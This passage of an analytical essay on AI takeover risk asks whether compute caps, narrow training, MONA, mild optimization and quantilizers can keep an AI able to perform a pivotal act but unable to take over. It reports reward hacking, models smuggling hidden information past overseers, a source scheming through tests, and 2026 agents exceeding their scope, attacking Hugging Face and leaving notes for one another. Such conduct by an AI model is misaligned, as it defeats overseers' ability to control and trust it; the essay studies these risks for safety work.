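Defenders of counting can reasonably reply that memorization is less of a problem today partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that avoid it, and nobody has done the same for scheming. The addition problems were also all of one kind, while a plan for a pivotal act would be very unlike anything in an AI's training, and training can't correct the AI's mistakes by having it carry out such plans.

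Still, an AI can propose mostly harmless plans even if most successful plans are lethal. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful plans would kill everyone. If an AI has learned from human writing to propose each harmless plan 10,000 times as often as each lethal one, about 91 per cent of the successful plans it proposes will be harmless. If it proposes each harmless plan only ten times as often, about 1 per cent will be. We can't tell from the count alone which ratio is more realistic.

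Belrose and Pope also consider what happens when a search gets larger. They imagine a hospital that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and uses the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans, they expect the system to find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring program, such as a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to propose blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the scoring program was trained on ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an especially low score.

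A larger search can therefore make a system's plans worse, by finding ones that exploit errors in its scoring program. This somewhat eases the worry about takeover, but it also makes a pivotal act harder, because those plans won't work in the world. To find a plan that works, the system would need a scoring program that modeled the world well, and that program might give a high score to a takeover.

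### A toy search

Calling a search "strong" leaves out how many plans it has to examine. Suppose an AI proposes plans one after another and can recognize one that would work. If a share p of its proposals would work, its chance of finding at least one working plan in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives this chance for two AIs, one whose proposals are a thousand times as likely to work as the other's.

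| Plans tried | One in a million works | One in a thousand works |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

The better AI needs only a thousandth as many tries, so its advantage is equivalent to having a thousand times as much compute. Suppose each try takes 100,000 tokens. The 16 chips in the earlier example, which produce about two billion tokens a day, would need about 16 months to try 10 million plans. The cluster of 100,000 chips would need less than two hours.

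A compute limit can therefore stop a real search, although it would make no difference to a time machine. The limit becomes less effective as search methods improve. If the share of good proposals were a thousand times higher, the 16 chips would almost certainly find a working plan within half a day. That improvement would take a little over six years if the share tripled every year.

All of this assumes that the AI can tell when a plan would work. It can evaluate a chess position or check a formal proof, but the success of a plan to shut down every AI project depends on how governments, companies and soldiers would respond. If the AI can't check a plan without trying it in the world, ten million plans are no more useful than one, because it doesn't know which to choose. Better proposals raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but only from one in a million to one in a thousand.

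Even a fairly accurate check can approve far more failing plans than working ones. Suppose one proposal in a million would work, and the check approves all of those plus one in every thousand that would fail. Out of 10 million proposals, it approves 10 working plans and about 10,000 failing ones, so an approved plan has only a 0.1 per cent chance of working. Examining 10 billion proposals would not change that chance, but improving the proposals would. If one in a thousand would work, about half of the approved plans would work too. When checking is unreliable, an AI's poor judgement therefore restrains it more than a compute limit does.

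*AGI Ruin* emphasizes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI would leave nobody to try again. A misaligned AI faces a similar problem, because it can't practise taking over the world, and if its first attempt fails, people may shut it down and watch its successors much more closely. This probably raises the takeover threshold, although many different AIs could each make a first attempt.

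### Two searches in one system

Step 3 of the objection is a comparison between two such searches. Suppose that one in a million of an AI's proposals would achieve a pivotal act and one in a billion would achieve a takeover. After 10 million tries, the AI would almost certainly have found a plan for a pivotal act but would have only a 1 per cent chance of having found one for a takeover, even if it looked for both. A usable window would exist, and a limit on running compute could keep the AI inside it. If the rates were reversed, the AI would probably find a takeover plan long before it found a plan for a pivotal act.

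Nobody has measured either rate. A takeover plan has more options because it doesn't have to leave anyone alive, but it also has to overcome people who would willingly help with a pivotal act.

Ngo hoped that training could also make an AI put very different amounts of effort into the two searches. He asked whether people could get AIs only just capable of plans and research beyond human ability to spend 99 per cent of their time on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky warned in reply that for the AI that designs microscopic machines, even 1 per cent spent on killing its operators would be too much. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never completed the thought.

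Yudkowsky's reply assumes that killing the operators is much easier than the task, as the toy search shows. If the AI tries 10 million plans for its task, 1 per cent of that effort is enough to try about 100,000 ways of killing its operators. If one in 10,000 would work, it will almost certainly find one. If they are as rare as working plans for the task, its chance is about 10 per cent, and if only one in a billion would work, its chance is 0.01 per cent. Killing the operators could plausibly be much easier than designing machines able to hunt down every GPU on Earth. It is much less plausible that it would be much easier than finding hidden data centres in satellite images. An AI that killed a few operators would also still be far from able to take over the world.

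Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would divide its thoughts in this way, because in a search for ways to get a machine built, persuading people to build it and designing it are both steps towards the goal. Ngo agreed that the categories were rough but thought training might still produce a real division, much as people have evolved to treat thinking and moving about as different activities. When Ngo later summarized Yudkowsky as believing that no training method could produce the 99 to 1 split, Yudkowsky clarified that the first methods people came up with would not produce it in the time available.

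### Could training leave blind spots?

Ngo asked why people couldn't train a search to have blind spots or to follow rules that override its conclusions. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would have limits, but not ones that people could exploit by spotting something it had missed. If people can see a way for it to get a certain number of paperclips, they should expect it to get at least that many, by the same method or a better one.

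Ngo then asked why training should produce such a thorough search when many other kinds of mind might score equally well. Yudkowsky said that it depends on how strongly training optimizes. A difficult problem contains many smaller ones, and a set of patterns that work well together can solve them all. He expected training to find such a set before it found a separate trick for each small problem. The red-car argument applies the same reasoning to abilities, and it is a reason to expect that a blind spot in one place would interfere with useful thinking elsewhere.

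People, however, are capable searchers with large blind spots. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* itself observes that someone who wanted to rescue their mother from a fire would never think of blowing up the building, because people don't consider plans they find appalling. This blind spot doesn't make a good firefighter any worse at rescuing people. Yudkowsky's other example is less reassuring, because it involves a search without this blind spot. Some biologists once expected natural selection among small groups to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, which the theorists hadn't thought of because it was so ugly.

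Ngo argued that training could also encourage early AIs to fall well short of the ideal searcher, just as people from different cultures have very different goals, rules and degrees of conformity. He told Yudkowsky that the argument relied too much on one very general idea. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo might feel this way because he didn't understand the idea, and recalled that Hanson had made the same complaint while trusting worse abstractions. The exchange doesn't settle much, because a general idea can be correct and still fail to predict what the first AIs of a certain strength will be like.

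In tests during 2026, AI agents sometimes acted outside their assigned scope, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents show that current training doesn't reliably keep an agent's search within the limits its developers intended, even when the agent is far too weak to take over. Training may still be able to create reliable blind spots, since nobody knows how well the developers could have done if they had made this their first priority. The incidents also don't show that an agent able to plan a pivotal act could plan a takeover, because breaking into one company is much easier than either.

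A blind spot might also hold in a small search but fail in a larger one. Suppose training leaves an AI proposing a harmful plan only once in 100 million tries. In a test of 10,000 tries, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that no such plan appears. If the AI then makes a billion tries in deployment, it will propose about ten.

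## Can the search be limited enough to restore a usable window?

Developers could respond to the search objection by deliberately weakening the search, for example by restricting what the AI knows, how far ahead it plans, or how hard it looks for the best plan. In 2021 Yudkowsky said the discussion kept coming back to what people would do with a weakened AI. He gave the example of a rock, which would be very safe but is no use unless someone can save the world with it. Like a limit on running compute, a weaker search helps only if it hinders a takeover more than a pivotal act.

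### A narrow subject matter

Developers could teach an AI chemistry and engineering but nothing about psychology, politics or computer security. Yudkowsky expected any practical alignment method to be 98 per cent this kind of restriction, keeping the AI away from unnecessary topics close to dangerous abilities, and 2 per cent letting it think about one dangerous topic without devising a way to kill everyone.

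A commenter on Arnold's post gave an example of a hard but harmless search. With unlimited computing power and an exact simulation of atoms, a program could try every arrangement of 100 atoms until it found the smallest one that works as an OR gate, a basic part of a computer. This search is harmless because 100 atoms are too few to make anything that can plot against people. But a search through much larger arrangements might turn up a design that contains a computer running an AI.

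According to another commenter, this kind of safety requires that people can state the goal completely within the AI's small world and that the AI cannot work out that a larger world exists. Chess programs meet both conditions, but an AI that plans to burn all GPUs meets neither, because its machines have to find chips in real buildings and get past the chips' owners. Even an instruction to spare the chips in pacemakers gives the AI information about people.

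To keep the AI narrow, people would have to split the pivotal act into closed problems and combine the answers themselves. That might work for reading satellite images or designing a single component. It is less likely to work when most of the difficulty is in how the parts interact.

### Raising a limit slowly

Yudkowsky suggested that developers limit an AI's attention span or some other internal setting, then raise the limit slowly and never further than the task needs. They would try the task at the lowest setting and raise it only when the AI failed.

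Raising capability in small steps makes it easier to stop inside a usable window, but it doesn't create one. If the pivotal threshold is 140 and the takeover threshold is 160, developers who raise capability five points at a time will stop at about 140 or 145. If the thresholds are swapped, they will pass the takeover threshold before the AI can carry out a pivotal act.

The limit can also fail because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a short attention span achieves little if the AI can still see anything that carries information about earlier events. An AI that forgets everything after an hour could leave itself notes, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages for one another.

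A slow increase protects people best if trouble appears early and in a mild form. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once somebody aims for it, which gives some reason to doubt that trouble will appear this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions a factory that made huge, useless nails after its quota changed from number to weight. The measure and the real goal can improve together for a while and diverge only when the optimization gets stronger.

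*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the last form, an adversary exploits the measure. This form is the hardest to notice in advance, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and one that arises inside the AI's own search won't appear until the search is powerful. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. If they are right, even ten increases in optimization without a problem are weak evidence that the next one is safe.

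### Limits built into training

Developers can also change what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The program may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers would reject, which is called "reward hacking".

Some simple remedies have done badly in recent tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned small grid puzzles into text and gave each one a visible score and a hidden score for safety. Training on the visible score widened the gap between the two in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one. Prompting them to explore, assigning credit to their actions more precisely and encouraging varied choices all failed to solve the problem.

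Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, had more success by limiting how training could change a model. They found that the main direction of change shifted much more in runs that produced reward hacking than in clean runs. When they allowed changes only along directions taken from a clean reference, models working on mathematics took longer to start exploiting shortcuts and kept more of their real ability. A delay is useful to someone who plans to stop training early, but the method needs a clean run as its reference, and nobody has one for a pivotal act.

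Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a limit on the planning span itself in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an AI can learn to take an innocent-looking first step because it makes a later trick possible. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The AI can still follow a long plan, but training teaches it only the foresight that the overseer approves of.

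The team compared this method with ordinary training in three settings:

- In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as the team confirmed with tests the model had not written.
- In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The team had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it didn't.
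- The third was a grid in which a program should push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with one box so that it could push in both.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original team's released data for a neural network in the third setting. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. When Heath used an overseer that had learned from examples, the best run again showed no hacking, but the program did what he intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the program may have learned too little to push the box reliably, which would also make it unlikely to find the trick with the camera.

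The overseer must not judge an action by its real results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the outcome, the model again learned to smuggle nationality into its summaries. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. A complete blueprint for a microscopic machine might count as one step, so developers would have to break it into pieces small enough for people to evaluate.

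MONA would probably rule out a pivotal act that depends on ideas people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who shared their initial view would have withheld approval. Monitoring data centres would be less affected, since inspectors can understand most of the steps.

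MONA also does little to create a usable window. It removes a reward for long deceptive plans, but a model that learned to make such plans elsewhere, such as from its original training text, would keep that ability. Unless the ability fails to develop, MONA makes a takeover attempt less likely without raising the takeover threshold.

### Stopping at good enough

An AI might also be safer if it didn't try so hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, but a maximizer may keep going even if it gets no credit for a second car, because it can always make it more likely that at least one car is pink, say by raising the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. In the extreme case, it turns everything within reach into pink cars, in case something is wrong with the first.

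If the developers told the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, it could still choose an extreme plan with a 99.999999 per cent chance. It could also satisfy the rule by building a maximizer and handing it the job, which might be the easiest plan to think of.

Arbital suggests combining mild optimization with a small goal and a penalty for side effects. This suits the car much better than a pivotal act, which by definition changes the whole world. For a pivotal act, people would have to exempt the intended change from the penalty while still penalizing everything else.

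### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact way to limit a search. Her 2016 paper describes a "quantilizer", which starts from a source of proposals that people trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the proposals by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the source. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among proposals the source might produce.

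Suppose the source makes 1,000 proposals and one is harmful. A maximizer will choose the harmful one if it has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100, so its chance of choosing the harmful proposal is at most 1 in 100. That is ten times the chance of choosing it at random from all 1,000.

The same reasoning works for any source. If D(a) is the probability that the source proposes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

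Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action would do and adding up over all the actions gives Taylor's bound:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the source ÷ q.

MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), notes that picking from the top 10 per cent causes at most ten times as much expected harm as relying on the source, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most a hundred times as much. No other strategy gets a higher expected score within the same limit on expected harm. A quantilizer is also less likely than the AI with the 95 per cent rule to build a maximizer, provided the trusted source would very rarely propose building one.

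For a pivotal act, q has to be very small. If one proposal in 10^9 would achieve the act and the score puts those proposals at the top, q must be about 10^-9. That is about 30 bits of selection, because halving the field 30 times leaves about one proposal in 10^9. If one proposal in 10^12 would be catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is at most 10^-12 ÷ 10^-9, or 1 in 1,000. If one in 10^9 would be, the bound is 1 and gives no guarantee of safety.

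In general, the bound is the share of catastrophic proposals divided by the share of pivotal ones. The table gives its value for several pairs of rates.

| Pivotal proposals | Selection needed | If 1 in 10^9 is catastrophic | If 1 in 10^12 is | If 1 in 10^15 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 | 20 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10^9 | 30 bits | No guarantee | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
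| 1 in 10^12 | 40 bits | No guarantee | No guarantee | 1 in 1,000 |

Whether a quantilizer restores a usable window therefore depends on how rare catastrophic plans are, compared with pivotal ones, in the source it draws from. If Bensinger is right that most successful plans are lethal, a quantilizer that drew at random from every possible plan would fail, but one that drew from human proposals might not.

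The bound is a worst case, in which every catastrophic proposal scores in the top fraction. If catastrophic proposals were spread evenly across the ranking, the chance of choosing one would stay at 1 in 10^12 however small q became. The actual ranking is probably closer to the worst case, because plans that seize a lot of resources tend to be effective as well as dangerous.

### Where the trusted proposals come from

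*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and then asks where trusted distributions come from. For a pivotal act, human proposals are the safest source but may not be good enough. A quantilizer can't choose a plan its source never proposes, and Yudkowsky thinks people have searched for a feasible pivotal act and found none. A more capable AI would propose working plans more often, but people would have less reason to trust it.

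They could not establish that trust by testing either. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one proposal in 10^12 is catastrophic, they would have to examine about three trillion proposals and find no catastrophic ones. If each proposal took 100,000 tokens, the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would need more than 60 years just to generate them. A scheming source could also behave well throughout the test.

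Someone also has to score the proposals. Another commenter on Arnold's post calculated that if one plan in 100 million is good and a person needs ten hours to judge each plan, finding a good one takes about 100,000 years. Someone replied that people could compare plans and move step by step towards the better ones. That would be much faster, but each step changes the source of the next proposals, so Taylor's bound for the original source no longer applies. If a program scores the plans instead, its mistakes determine which ones rank highest.

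The harm of a plan may also be hard to define. Taylor's bound holds for every measure of harm, so nobody has to write down the right one. But to apply the bound, people still need to know that the source does little harm by the right measure, and they would have to estimate the harm its proposals would do if the AI carried them out. A person's proposal to shut down a country's power grid does no damage if nobody can carry it out, but the same proposal from an AI that controls the grid could kill thousands.

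Selection also builds up over a series of decisions. An agent that picks from the better half of its options 30 times applies about as much selection as one that makes a single choice with q = 10^-9. So a quantilizer that looks very cautious at each step of a year-long project may not be cautious overall. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

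Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when a plan may turn out much worse than its score but not much better. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only plain imitation offers any guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three simple computer games, deliberately using scores that didn't match the intended goal. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward but got points for leaning forward, and a maximizer learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and only when they imitated the best 1 per cent of human attempts. In the other two games they did slightly worse than imitation, although in theory they should have had an advantage in one of those, a pinball game.

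Picking the best 1 per cent takes fewer than seven bits of selection, well below 30. The essay *when to use quantilization* leaves open whether any pivotal task would suit the method. Quantilizers are described on LessWrong as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Blocked plans and their close relatives

Developers who discover a dangerous kind of plan will want to forbid it, but the AI may then turn to a similar plan that they haven't forbidden. Yudkowsky called this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of making people happy, which eventually thinks of giving them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it starts to research a new one. After further patches, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running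 an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it. Finally, it becomes too capable for the programmers to change, and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

This happens when the AI is searching for anything that scores well and the world contains too many similar options for people to list. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square works in almost the same way. People can rarely be that certain about real plans. Arbital therefore recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. But a list of permitted actions that people already understand might leave out everything that could achieve a pivotal act.

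Christiano replied in the comments that the example mainly shows why nobody should build an AI that maximizes an explicit goal with penalties attached, and he doubted that reasonable developers would. Yudkowsky bet that the alternative Christiano favoured, an AI that acts on people's approval, would end up with the same problem. The MONA experiments partly support both views. Approval prevented the multi-step tricks in three small settings, but in the loan task a trick returned when approval depended on results.

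Blocking probably works better with a quantilizer than with a maximizer. Suppose one proposal in 10^9 is pivotal and one in 10^9 is catastrophic, so that Taylor's bound on the chance of catastrophe guarantees nothing. If the developers' rules remove 99 per cent of the catastrophic proposals and leave the pivotal ones, the bound falls to 1 in 100. The same rules would help much less with a maximizer, because it would still choose a catastrophic proposal if any of those remaining had the highest score.

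### Competing with a system that has no limits

All these limits slow developers down or make their systems less capable. Testing ten settings for a month each would take a developer ten months, which could be most or all of its lead over less careful groups. Companies also have a commercial reason to use whatever training produces the highest scores, and Farquhar and colleagues themselves don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

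A quantilizer would be especially slow. With q = 10^-9, it needs about a billion proposals to find one in the top fraction. At 100,000 tokens each, this would take the 100,000 chips about eight days and the earlier group of 16 chips about 130 years. A rival with no such limit would have no bound on the harm, but it could develop its most promising proposals further and might find a working plan after a few thousand tries.

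A compute cap would give the careful group more time, and a cap on the compute used to run AI systems would also limit its rivals' searches directly. If an AI can draw only N proposals and takes the one with the highest score, any given proposal is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it was to be drawn in a single try. A cap that allows a million tries therefore has much the same effect as a quantilizer with q = one in a million, even if the developer has no interest in safety. The cap offers less protection if the developer has trained its AI to propose dangerous plans more often.

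But if only one proposal in a billion contains the plan, a million tries would give the careful group only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Governments would have to let that group use far more computing power than anyone else, and inspectors would need to confirm that it was running a quantilizer and not a maximizer.
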